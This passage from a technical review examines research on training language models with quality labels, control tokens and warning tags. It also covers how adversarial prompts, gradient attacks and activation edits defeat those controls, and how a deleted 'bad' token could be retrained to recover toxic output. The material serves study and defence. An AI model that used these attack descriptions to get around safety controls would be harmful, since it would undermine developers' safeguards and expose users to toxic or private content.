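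The tokens helped only when the model had already learned what they meant. There were only 80 test tasks, and adding the tokens to the reinforcement learning stage gained nine tasks for Qwen and two for Llama. The labelled fine-tuning made a bigger difference, but it also used five times as many training examples, counting repeats. Zhong and colleagues list five passes over 1,440 labelled runs, against two passes over 720 successful runs for the comparison. The labels may therefore account for only part of the gain.

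In the best Qwen run, the randomness of the model's choices fell by about half during training while the reward rose, so the improvement did not come from more random behaviour.

Reinforcement learning also changes what the tokens do. It rewards real success whichever token is present, so it pushes the model to succeed even with the low-reward token in the prompt. A penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model works against this. If training went far enough, the good behaviour would no longer depend on the high-reward token, and the attempts would become alike again. Zhong and colleagues use the high-reward token in their final tests and don't report success rates with the low-reward token or with no token, so their results don't show how far this went.

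### Hindsight self-distillation

A more direct way to make good behaviour the default is to show the feedback to a teacher and hide it from the student. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, study this approach, hindsight self-distillation, in agents that use software tools. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. Each step of training works as follows:

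1. The student takes an action, having seen only what has happened so far.
2. The environment responds, for example with a result or an error message.
3. The teacher reads the response and gives its own probabilities for each token of the action that the student took.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In symbols, the loss is the average over the action's tokens of

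KL( student(· | h, a_{<j}) ‖ teacher(· | h, f, a_{<j}) )

where h is the history, f is the environment's response, and a_{<j} is the part of the action before token j. Only the teacher receives f.

Suppose an agent asks a booking tool for a flight and writes the day before the month. The tool returns an error message with the required format, which puts the year first. A teacher that has read the error gives a higher probability to starting the date with the year. The student learns to start with the year too, although it has not seen the error when it writes the date. Only the student runs when the agent is in use.

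The method is designed to pass the label-removal test. It could also use an ordinary quality label if only the teacher saw "Quality: good". A perfect student would then write what a filtered model writes, including the confident mistakes that the labeller lets through.

Guo and colleagues found that self-distillation alone achieved little, so they also trained the model to predict the environment's response to each action. They call the combined method SELF. The table shows how often agents completed a simulated customer-service task at least once in four tries.

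| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 35.7% |
| SDPO, an earlier self-distillation method | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| GRPO, with task rewards | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| SELF | 38.7% | 43.2% |

With the smaller model, the SELF teacher succeeded 46.7% of the time when it could see the feedback, 19.5 points better than the original model. The student, which worked without feedback, was 11.5 points better than the original, so much of the benefit had moved into the default behaviour, but not all of it. Putting less weight on predicting responses raised the teacher's success rate to 49.1% but lowered the student's to 36.5%, so a stronger teacher didn't guarantee a better student.

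When Guo and colleagues added the correct outcome and an explicit success or failure verdict, similar to a quality label, to SDPO's feedback, the smaller model's success rate fell from 30.4% to 22.5%, below that of the untrained model. The larger model also fell below its starting level. This may be because a teacher model given the correct outcome favours actions that make sense only with that information, which the student doesn't have.

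SELF learns from tool results and other observations, which show what happened without rating it. The student may have learned how the tools behave without learning any norm for using them. According to Guo and colleagues, a related method by Thomas Kleine Buening and others uses the user's next message as the teacher's feedback. A message of thanks or complaint is much closer to a quality label than a tool result is.

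### When the feedback is wrong

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. A wrong critique of an earlier answer may lead the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. When the critique is instead a label for the answer that follows, as in the feedback-conditional policy, training on a wrong answer labeled "correct" teaches the model to give that answer when asked for a correct one.

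The experiments above give little evidence on the second danger because their labels are unusually reliable. Luo and colleagues show their critic the correct answer, and Zhong and colleagues assign tokens with a program that compares each run with a known solution. Their set-ups would make it fairly easy to test the effect of labeller errors. A developer could hide the correct answers from GPT-5-nano, let it praise some wrong solutions, and train on the resulting critiques. The developer could then use the hidden answers to check whether asking for a "correct" solution produced more of the errors that the critic tends to miss.

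Chain of Hindsight may contain an accidental version of such a test. Three of its published templates reverse the labels; one, for example, puts "bad" before the preferred answer. These could be misprints. If they were used in training, some sequences taught the opposite of the human ratings, but Liu and colleagues report no experiment that would reveal the effect.

Self-distillation could make labelling errors harder to undo, because the distilled model has no label to remove. In a conditionally trained model, an error is tied to a label that the developer can change or leave out. Suppose a user thanks an assistant for saying that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the teacher treats the thanks as evidence that the answer was right, it raises the probability of "Sydney", and the student learns to give that answer by default. But the teacher may also have learned that the capital is Canberra,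 so the outcome depends on whether the feedback outweighs that earlier learning.

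## Pretraining on text marked good or bad

Fine-tuning on rated answers starts with a model that has already learned to imitate internet text, including its insults. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues instead used labels from the start of pretraining. They trained small language models on text in which nearly every sentence carried a token marking it as good or bad, then compared the results with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the scores behind those tokens.

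Labeled pretraining predates the 2023 study. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a 2019 model called CTRL was trained with a control code, such as the source's web domain, in front of each document, so that users could later request text of that kind. Unlike a domain name, which identifies a text's source, the tokens in the 2023 study marked text as good or bad. Later work on tagged pretraining builds on the 2023 study, although that study's models were far smaller than anything a developer would release today.

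### Three automatic labellers

Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. There were three tasks, each with its own labeller:

- For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.
- For personal data, a program called Scrubadub counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names, per character of text.
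- For Python style, a program called pycodestyle counted breaches of PEP 8, the language's style guide, per character of code.

Each sentence, or each line of code, had its own token. An invented passage from the personal-data task might look like this, with the tokens written as words in brackets:

> (good) The library opens at nine. (bad) For a key, write to ann@example.org.

This worked much better than a single label for the whole document.

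In the personal-data and Python tasks, text was marked bad if it contained a single detected problem. For the toxicity task, Korbak and colleagues said in a forum discussion of the paper that they marked only about the safest 5% of sentences good and the rest bad. Most of the sentences marked bad were therefore ordinary.

The labellers also differed in how closely they matched the norm. A style checker's rules are nearly identical to the standard it enforces. Scrubadub is a cruder measure of privacy, because it also looks for the names of people, places and organisations. From that description, it would mark "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as bad, although the sentence reveals nothing private about anyone.

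### The rival methods and their costs

The filtered models trained only on the better-scoring documents. In the toxicity task these were the best quarter, repeated about four times to use up the same number of tokens. A second method, unlikelihood training, imitates good sentences as usual but trains against bad ones. For each token x in a bad sentence, it maximises

α log(1 − π(x))

where π(x) is the model's probability for that token and α sets the strength. The term grows as the token becomes less likely.

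The two remaining methods weight sentences instead of sorting them. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a sentence's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is its score. Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts an estimate of the expected score from R.

All of these methods reduced undesirable text, but by very different amounts. In the toxicity task, the classifier gave samples from the ordinary model an average toxicity probability of 0.0141, against 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. The two weighting methods improved the scores only slightly, possibly because of their settings. For toxicity, R runs from −1 to 0, and the chosen β for reward-weighted regression was 1, so even the most toxic sentence kept 37% of the weight of a non-toxic one, and the model still learned to imitate it.

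To see what each method cost in ability, Korbak and colleagues trained the finished models further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These are the average scores:

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
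| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training barely reduced performance here, and the differences of less than a point are within the noise. The model also predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than an ordinarily pretrained one, but its samples were a little less varied.

Code was the exception, with filtering producing neater Python than conditional training. On HumanEval, a benchmark that runs a model's code to see whether it works, the methods that used scores trailed ordinary pretraining by a wider margin than on the language tasks. Only filtering caught up, and only when each model had 100 tries at a problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two weighting methods. In this task, the good token meant that code followed the style guide according to pycodestyle, which doesn't run the code it checks. The labels therefore didn't train a model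 to write working code when asked for good code.

The comparison with filtering is not quite fair, because the filter removed whole documents while the tokens marked single sentences. A document with a good average score can still contain a rude sentence, which the filtered model learns to imitate with no token marking it as bad. Korbak calls this mismatch unfortunate in his thesis, and explains that filtering out single sentences would have made it harder to generate complete documents.

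### Adversarial prompts

The study included a demanding version of the contrary-context test, in which a second language model wrote prompts meant to provoke the unwanted behaviour. Over ten rounds, this model was given the more successful earlier prompts as examples. When Korbak and colleagues tested a conditionally trained model, they put the good token before the hostile prompt, so the token marked as good a text that would usually have been marked bad in training.

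Conditional training and filtering resisted attack best overall. On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained model's average score after ten rounds was as little as a tenth of the ordinary model's. But every method's scores kept rising without clearly leveling off, so a more persistent adversary would probably have raised them further.

Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. The most effective prompt that the paper prints drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditional one and 0.008 from the unlikelihood one. Of the methods tested, only unlikelihood training lowers the probability of bad text. That may explain its robustness on toxicity, but it also seems to have damaged the model, which did very badly at predicting the last words of passages.

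The printed prompts for personal data show the opposite of the average result. The worst prompt for the ordinary model drew 0.036 detections per character, while the worst for the conditional model drew 0.058, or one item every 17 characters. The conditional model's prompt was a list of five email addresses, and at that rate the replies must have been almost entirely more addresses.

This is what the conditioning formula would lead us to expect, since nearly every likely continuation of five email addresses is another address. A few examples can't overturn an average taken over ten trials, but they do show that the good token gave way completely in some contexts. (The Python prompts show a similar reversal, 0.71 against 0.41, but those scores include the prompt as well as the reply.)

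### Labels from the start or near the end

Would it have been enough to add the labels later? Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were halfway or nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and used labelled text for the rest. All the models saw the same total amount of text. In the personal-data task the scores were:

| Labels introduced | Labelled tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
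| Halfway | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| For the last tenth | about 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last run, and Korbak repeats the figure in his thesis, but it can't be right because the model had already used 2.97 billion of its 3.32 billion tokens. It is almost certainly a slip for 0.33 billion, since the description of the set-up gives 300 million and the captions give 330 million. The passage containing the 3.3 billion figure also describes early labelling as two to three times more effective than the shortest late run, but the printed scores differ by a factor of 1.8.

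Early labelling also made the models more resistant to adversarial attacks. On personal data, the adversary needed ten rounds to bring the fully labelled model to the score a late-labelled model reached after one.

Korbak and colleagues suggest a "fresh start" explanation, that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but admit they have no strong evidence for it. Their main comparison can't establish it, because the model trained with labels from the start also saw twice or ten times as many labelled tokens as the others. The models given labels later were also at a disadvantage because the tokens marking text as good or bad were new to them. Adding these tokens caused a noticeable drop in performance for the first 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shortest run.

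The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the usual way of making an assistant, because the experimenters tried it with a penalty for drift and could not get competitive results. They expect pretraining with labels to need more feedback than reinforcement learning does to produce a usable assistant, and recommend such pretraining to reduce how much reinforcement learning is needed afterwards. On the other hand, even their shortest run with labels added late used 10% of the training budget, while fine-tuning at the time typically used less than 2%, so labels added at a realistic late stage might have done worse still.

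### The scorer that set the labels also graded the results

Detoxify both labelled the training text for toxicity and scored the model's samples. The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 therefore measures how well the model learned to produce text that Detoxify rates as non-toxic. The score could fall this much whether the model had learned to be civil or only to avoid whatever Detoxify flags. The other two tasks have the same weakness, though it matters least for Python style, where passing the checker is nearly the same as following the style rules.

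Other researchers had already seen the problem. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested filtering a model's output with a separate classifier, so that Perspective API, a widely used scorer, would not both select the output and evaluate it. But the paper still used Perspective API to filter the training data, because it most closely matched the final evaluation.

The experiment could have included a labeller-error test with little extra work. People could have picked out rude sentences that Detoxify passes and harmless ones that it flags, and the experimenters could have counted how often each kind appeared after the good token. A model that had learned the norm would write fewer rude sentences than its labels allowed. In the personal-data task, the experimenters could have checked whether the model stopped naming cities.

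Korbak and colleagues argue that conditional training should exploit a scorer's mistakes less than reinforcement learning, because it doesn't search for the highest score. They compare it to quantilization, a proposal in AI safety research that an agent should choose at random from, say, the best 5% of its options instead of taking the single best. The limit on how much copying successes can raise an action's probability applies here too. If the labeller marks 5% of sentences good, conditioning can make a sentence it wrongly marks good at most 20 times as common as it was on the internet. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no such limit. The limit is weaker for longer texts. For ten sentences with independent labels, all marked good, it is a factor of 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. The limit also helps little when the mistakes are common to begin with, as with a labeller that regularly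 marks politely worded slurs good.

### What happens without the good token

Korbak and colleagues always supplied the good token when they sampled from a conditionally trained model. For toxicity and personal data, they put it at the start and then blocked both the good and bad tokens so that the model could not generate them. The model learns to generate these tokens because the training loss includes them. Since 95% of the toxicity labels were bad, without the block the model might well have generated the bad token before its next sentence.

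As a result, only the first sentence of each sample had its own label, whereas in training only 1% of sentences lacked one. The experimenters had left these unlabelled at random, which made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text. By the averaging rule, an exact learner would sometimes write a bad second sentence, because that sentence had no label. The low scores must therefore depend partly on mild sentences tending to follow mild ones. When writing Python, the model could add a new good token before every line.

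This was not a label-removal test, because the model could see the first token throughout. The same rule suggests that, without a label, an exact learner would be as toxic as an ordinary model, and only slightly more toxic with the bad label. If 5% of the text averages 0.0011 and all of it averages 0.0141, the remaining 95% averages about 0.0148.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) did run the test, at about the same time and on much larger models. They scored passages of 2,000 tokens for toxicity with Perspective API. They then added a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" to 90% of the passages that scored below 0.1, and a matching sentence saying the post was toxic to 90% of those that scored 0.5 or more. About 65% of the passages had no label, so an unlabelled prompt resembled most of the training data.

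Their measure was the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. The table shows how far each method reduced it, relative to ordinary pretraining on the same number of passages:

| Model size | Non-toxic label supplied | Same model, no label | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 59.7% | 5.4% | 16.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 63.5% | 9.2% | 16.5% |
| 8.3 billion | 69.5% | 13.4% | 19.6% |

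Most of the improvement disappears when the label is removed. The remaining improvement is smaller than the effect of filtering, but it grows with model size. The middle column may therefore show a norm beginning to influence the model's default behaviour.

The result may have a simpler explanation. Toxic passages made up 4.14% of the data, but since 90% of them carried a label, they made up only about 0.6% of the unlabelled passages. A model that fits the data well would learn that unlabelled text is probably not very toxic. It could therefore produce less toxic text without the label, even if it had learned nothing beyond the labels. Larger models fit their data better, which could also account for the trend.

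One of the team's variants supports this reading. It labelled only 11% of the least toxic passages and left the rest in the unlabelled pool, which made that pool cleaner. The default behaviour then improved more than before in three of the four comparisons (by 11.8% against 6.8% in the smallest), while the label became less effective in all four. Choosing the unlabelled sentences at random, as the earlier study did with its 1%, would avoid this problem, and repeating that study with a larger unlabelled share would give a clearer test.

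The NVIDIA results also weaken the argument that filtering deprives a model of what it could have learned from the discarded text. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the 4.14% of passages that were toxic with others. At 8.3 billion parameters, the filtered model was nearly as good at recognising offensive language as the model trained on labelled text (61.0 against 61.7), and both were well ahead of the ordinary model (54.7). Discarding three-quarters of the documents is much harsher, so the harm from filtering may depend mostly on how much text a developer removes.

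These models share the other study's weakness: Perspective API supplied both the labels and the grades. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend the choice by citing earlier work that found a correlation of 0.97 between its scores and human ratings, though they also note that it is biased against marginalised communities. Even with a high correlation on ordinary model output, its scores can still differ from human ratings on some text, and training on its labels teaches the model to write whatever scores well.

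One of the paper's examples shows how little the label requires. The prompt breaks off partway through reporting what a woman asserted about African-Americans. The ordinary model completes it with a slur about laziness. With the non-toxic label, the model instead has her assert that African-Americans in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals" in voting rights. That is certainly more civil, but nothing in the training encouraged the model to make the statement accurate.

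### The bad mode stays in the model

A conditionally trained model can write bad text on request because the loss on text after a bad token counts as much as the loss on text after a good one. The model improves its predictions by learning to write convincing insults or plausible email addresses when the bad token appears. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic label would make a model produce toxic text in the same way.

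In the forum discussion, a commenter asked what the models wrote after the bad token. Korbak and colleagues replied that they tended to write toxic text, though not always, given how many ordinary sentences carried that token. They had not systematically compared the abilities of the two modes. The commenter hoped that the bad mode would turn out less capable, since it had also learned from faulty code, and suggested two precautions:

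- Delete the bad token from the model before releasing it, so that anyone who wanted the bad mode would have to rediscover the token's internal representation.
- Spoil the bad mode during training, for instance by replacing half of the text marked bad with random noise.

The respondent liked the first suggestion and added that developers could go further and block the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the token, perhaps just by subtracting the token's representation. The second suggestion seemed likely to backfire, because developers include bad text in training so that the good mode can learn from it too. Nobody in the discussion had tried either suggestion.

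Deleting the bad token would stop casual misuse, but the model would keep everything it learned to do after seeing that token. Someone with a copy of the model could train a replacement. Xue, Wang and Ji, whose learned labels appeared in the previous section, trained new tokens while keeping the rest of the network frozen, and an attacker should be able to do the same. A user without a copy could still elicit the behaviour through the context. Given the list of email addresses, the model produced more of them even with the good token in place and the bad one blocked.

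Filtering leaves less to recover, because the model has seen less of the bad text. For a developer who plans to publish a model's weights, that may matter more than a lower average score.

### Larger models

Another commenter wanted to see the experiment repeated on a model with billions of parameters. Korbak and colleagues were not sure what would happen, and offered only weak evidence: their scores had kept improving with more data. In the NVIDIA results, the label's effect grew with model size, which is encouraging on the narrow question of scale.

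Google soon used the idea in PaLM 2, a large commercial model from 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, its developers put control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data and still got good results on toxicity. Labelling all the data is therefore not essential, and labelling only some of it takes less work and still lets the model train on plenty of unlabelled text.

*Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) conjectures that Perspective API caused the poor calibration of PaLM 2's safety ratings. It notes that Google's report mentions Perspective API scores in training, and finds that those scores correlate with PaLM 2's ratings on a sample of 12,700 texts. The correlation doesn't establish what caused the poor calibration. The ratings also come from PaLM 2's safety feedback, so they don't show what the control tokens taught the model to write.

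More recently, Castillo and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, replacing the two tokens with 844 features supplied through a separate input. They tested this new design but didn't repeat the original comparison of good and bad tokens with filtering and ordinary pretraining at the larger size.

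## Harm tags and separate control inputs in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues put a token that labels text as good in the input and let the model continue from there. A developer can also leave the label out of the input and use the model's prediction of it. A model trained on enough text containing warning labels learns where a warning is likely to appear. While the model writes, a program can check that prediction and drop any draft likely to lead to a warning. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for this purpose in *Safety Pretraining*.

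### A warning token scattered through unsafe text

Maini and colleagues used two automatic labellers to score web text for harm, from 0 for text that suits everyone to 5 for threats, hate speech and instructions for crimes. One was Qwen2.5-7B, a language model working from a written rubric, and the other was a small classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. When the two disagreed, the researchers kept the higher score because they would rather flag some harmless text than miss harmful text.

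They then inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in each flagged passage. Here is an invented example, with the token written as a word in brackets:

> Wait until the (warning) family leaves for work, then try the back window.

The tokens make up 5% of a flagged passage's length and never appear in safe text. Using 5% gave a safer model than 3% or 10%. Maini and colleagues also included some tagged examples in the later instruction tuning so that the tokens kept their meaning.

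A good or bad token comes before a sentence and rates what follows. The warning token can come anywhere, so the model has to estimate at every position whether it is in the middle of a flagged passage. For an exact learner,

p(warning next | text) ≈ 0.05 × p(flagged | text)

If the text so far makes it 80% likely that the labellers flagged the passage, the warning token has a probability of about 4%. As the text continues, that probability rises and falls with the estimated chance that the labellers flagged the passage.

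The estimate is less reliable when the model is in use, because nobody inserts warnings then and an exact learner would treat their absence as evidence of safety. Only 0.6% of flagged passages would run for 100 tokens without a warning. If the words alone make a passage 99% likely to be a flagged one, 100 tokens without a warning would lower that probability to 37%. The model's prediction can still be useful for comparing two drafts, since the comparison depends only on which draft is more likely to attract a warning.

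### Safe Beam Search

Ordinary beam search writes several drafts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Safe Beam Search, the method of Maini and colleagues, adds a safety check:

1. Extend each draft with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended draft, compute the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half of the drafts with the highest warning probabilities.
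4. Keep the most probable of the remaining drafts, up to a fixed number, and repeat.

Take an invented draft that begins "To get into the house, first", and let the search keep one draft at a time.

| Next word | Probability | Chance of a warning after it |
|---|---|---|
| smash | 40% | 3.5% |
| force | 30% | 3.0% |
| ring | 20% | 0.2% |
| ask | 10% | 0.1% |

Ordinary beam search would continue with "smash". Safe Beam Search discards "smash" and "force" and continues with "ring".

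If the model produces the warning token anyway, generation stops, and the developer can show a standard refusal instead. The search always discards half of the drafts rather than applying a fixed standard of safety. It would therefore keep two of four words even if all four continued a burglary. It would also discard two if all four belonged to a cake recipe, and one of those might have led to the best recipe.

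### What the tag adds to the other data

Maini and colleagues changed the training text in other ways too. They had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe passages as educational material, such as a parent's explanation of a lynching photograph to a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics involved.

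To measure safety, they counted how often a model complied with harmful requests. They first tuned each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, then trained it further on school mathematics problems. Such training is harmless in itself but tends to wear away refusals. These are the compliance rates afterwards, with each row from the third onwards adding to the one above:

| Pretraining | Harmful requests fulfilled |
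|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tokens and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

Training on filtered text alone made the model comply more often than training on raw text did. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten text, refusals and articles together lowered the compliance rate by almost 24 points, and the tag and the search lowered it by another 12.

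Those 12 points seem to come entirely from the search. With ordinary sampling, the safety-pretrained model fulfilled 23.0% of harmful requests. If that figure is for the tagged model, as seems likely, the tag did not improve default behaviour, since the same safety data without the tag gave 20.0%. This is the closest comparison here to a label-removal test, and the result is what the averaging rule would predict. Some of the 12 points may come from beam search itself, because the ordinary figures used random sampling and there is no comparison with plain beam search.

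Maini and colleagues argue that the tag must be present from pretraining onwards. A model trained with it only during instruction tuning fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests, nearly four times as many as the model with tags in pretraining. But they say the late-tag model had standard pretraining, so it presumably also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and articles. Without any tag, models fulfilled 38.8% of harmful requests after standard pretraining and 20.0% after pretraining that included those materials. If so, the tag and search cut the rate by about a quarter when the tag was added late and by more than half when it was added early. Early tagging still works better, but by much less than a factor of four.

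Nobody tested whether the trained model copies its labellers' mistakes, although the labellers made plenty that would suit such a test. Maini and colleagues tried out several language models as labellers. One gave an article about motorised sunglasses a harm score of 4, citing self-harm and radiation. Another gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for "illegal activity". They rejected both models, but the pair they chose also flags a good deal of harmless text. An experimenter could collect such passages and check whether the trained model predicts warnings in them. If it had learned what harm is, it would predict fewer than its labellers gave.

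The closest evidence is Maini and colleagues' finding that safety pretraining made the model, if anything, more helpful on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although they acknowledge elsewhere that refusals of harmless requests slightly reduced helpfulness. Neither they nor the follow-up study below left a whole category of harm out of the tagged data, so a test in new situations is also missing.

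### Recognising harm and avoiding it

In the follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the safety data first appeared. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Some got the tagged, rewritten and refusal data from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one group never got the safety data. The table gives the starting point that produced the safest model in each test.

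| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | From the start |
| Against optimised adversarial text | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Apart from the adversarial test, the best time to start tagging depends on how the developer generates text. Safe Beam Search needs a model that can recognise harm, and early tags seem to help with that. Sam and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish safe from unsafe passages using only the model's internal activations. The classifiers did best on models trained with warning tokens from the start, but those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

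A model can therefore be good at recognising harm without being especially inclined to avoid it. Next-token training does not teach it to connect the two. Recognising that a passage is the kind that gets flagged helps the model predict the rest of it, including the harmful part. Safe Beam Search adds the connection from outside the model, by using the model's recognition of harm to decide which drafts to drop. On the definition used here, a model that needs this search has not learned the norm, because its behaviour departs from the norm when the search is removed.

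The model's recognition of harm also reflects the labellers' standard. The linear classifiers used GPT-4o-mini's judgements as the correct answers, and one of the labellers that produced the tags had been trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores.

To explain why a delay helps under ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model that already understands language can absorb safety data more deeply. But a later start also means less safety data in total. They point out that safety didn't simply rise with the amount of safety data, but the benefits of more data and of waiting could together make an intermediate start the safest. Their error bars cover repeated sampling from the finished models, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would differ.

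The adversarial test is the exception in the table. In this test, an optimiser searched for text that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request. With Safe Beam Search, models that got the safety data midway resisted this better than models that had it from the start. A model that can recognise harm in ordinary web text apparently won't always recognise it in text designed to cause mistakes.

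### When the context chooses the label

Safe Beam Search depends on what the model infers from the text, and so does any model that has to work out for itself what kind of text it is continuing. For the mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit that Castillo and colleagues use as their example, the averaging rule is

p(next | text) = Σ_f p(next | text, f) × p(f | text)

where f is the source.

Let the prompt be "The film was", and say that the next word is "released" 40% of the time on Wikipedia and 4% of the time on Reddit. If both sources are equally likely, the model predicts "released" with a probability of 22%. Now put two chatty sentences in front of the prompt, each ten times as common on Reddit as on Wikipedia. The odds become 100 to 1 in favour of Reddit, and the probability of "released" falls to

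0.40 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99 ≈ 4.4%

The model has forgotten nothing about Wikipedia, but two sentences were enough to make it predict Reddit text instead.

If the developer supplies the label "Wikipedia", p(f | text) drops out of the calculation and the probability returns to 40%, unless the chatty sentences also change what would come next in a Wikipedia article. The list of email addresses overwhelmed the good token by changing what was likely to come next even in text labeled good. Putting the label in the prompt is also a problem because users can write there too.

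### An input that the text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues designed a model, MANCELLE, to deal with both problems. It has an encoder that reads only the labels and a decoder of equal depth that reads and writes the text. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every layer, but no information passes from the decoder to the encoder, so a user can fill the prompt with instructions and fake labels without changing how the model represents the real ones.

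The labels describe content rather than rate it. To get them, Castillo and colleagues ran the training text through another language model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features. Many features respond to a recognisable subject or style. A language model discarded the unclear ones, leaving 16,261 of 65,536. People who checked 150 of its decisions agreed with about 80% of them. The team then grouped similar features and picked 844 groups that covered the training text well.

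These 844 units are the model's label vocabulary. For each passage of roughly 250 tokens, the encoder receives the units that respond most strongly to the passage and some units absent from it. The number of each varies at random so the model doesn't depend on a fixed count. Training is ordinary next-token prediction with this extra input.

A decoder could do fairly well while ignoring the units, since it can usually predict what comes next from the earlier text. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between passages and shuffled the continuations, so that an article about bees might turn into one about mortgages. The units are the only clue to the new subject at these cuts.

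Information theory gives the size of the incentive. The units can lower the best achievable loss on a passage by

H(passage | text) − H(passage | text, units)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. If the earlier text leaves two equally likely subjects and the units settle which one it is, they save one bit. If a splice leaves 64 equally likely subjects, they save six.

Splicing had a modest effect. In a smaller version of the model, it strengthened the control by 12.2% at the highest setting without making the text less fluent. It didn't noticeably change how well the model resisted attacks.

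### Steering

To test the control, Castillo and colleagues asked the model for replies to everyday questions that also involved an unrelated concept, such as rental services or mortgages. A separate language model judged how clearly each reply included the concept, from 0 to 2. Its score matched a human rater's 60% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 54% of the time. None of the 100 concepts had been a target in the tested model's training, so this is a limited test of new situations. It shows that the model can follow new combinations of familiar units, but the concepts are topics, not standards of conduct.

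With the developer's units fully in control, MANCELLE's 3-billion-parameter version scored 1.31. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much more heavily trained model, scored 1.19 when the prompt asked for the concept. Qwen's writing was more fluent, scoring 1.57 out of 2 against MANCELLE's 0.97.

The same experiment contains a label-removal test. When the developer supplies no units, MANCELLE predicts them from the text so far and uses its own predictions as labels. In terms of the formula, p(f | text) is back, and with it the influence of whoever writes the context. The developer can also blend the two sets of units:

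| Weight on the developer's units | Concept score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.37 |
| Two-thirds | 0.57 |
| Five-sixths | 1.00 |
| All | 1.31 |

Without the supplied units, the requested concept almost disappears, as it should for a control that works as a switch. Even at half weight, the units inferred from the text mostly override the supplied ones.

### Text written to defeat the control

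Castillo and colleagues then ran a much harsher version of the contrary-context test than adding a few misleading sentences. An attacker added material to each question to make the model drop the concept while still writing fluently. In one attack, a language model proposed additions and kept those that worked. In another, a model learned to write them through reinforcement learning. The most demanding attack used the target model's own gradients to find inputs that no one could type.

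The fairest comparisons at this size are two versions of the open model Pythia-2.8B. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same steered conversations that MANCELLE was trained on, but put the concept in the prompt, either as an instruction or as a list of attributes.

| Model | Score before attack | Kept after searched additions | Concepts lost to the trained attacker | Kept after the gradient attack |
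|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE | 1.33 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pythia, instruction | 1.66 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, attribute list | 1.26 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

Models steered only by a prompt, with no such fine-tuning, did far worse. Qwen kept 26% of its score under the first attack, and SmolLM3-3B, another open model, kept 19%.

MANCELLE retained its label best in every column, and its lead grew as the attacks got stronger. After the first attack, though, Pythia with an instruction still scored higher, 1.41 against 1.23, because it had started so far ahead. That comparison favours Pythia somewhat, since its instructions took the same form in training and testing.

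The protection covers only text input. An attacker with a copy of the model can alter its internal activity directly, and MANCELLE resisted this no better than ordinary methods did. One such attack removed 39% of the concept score while leaving the replies reasonably fluent, which ranked MANCELLE in the middle of the methods compared. Developers who publish a model's weights can't rely on this control to restrain people who download them.

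### The matched comparison

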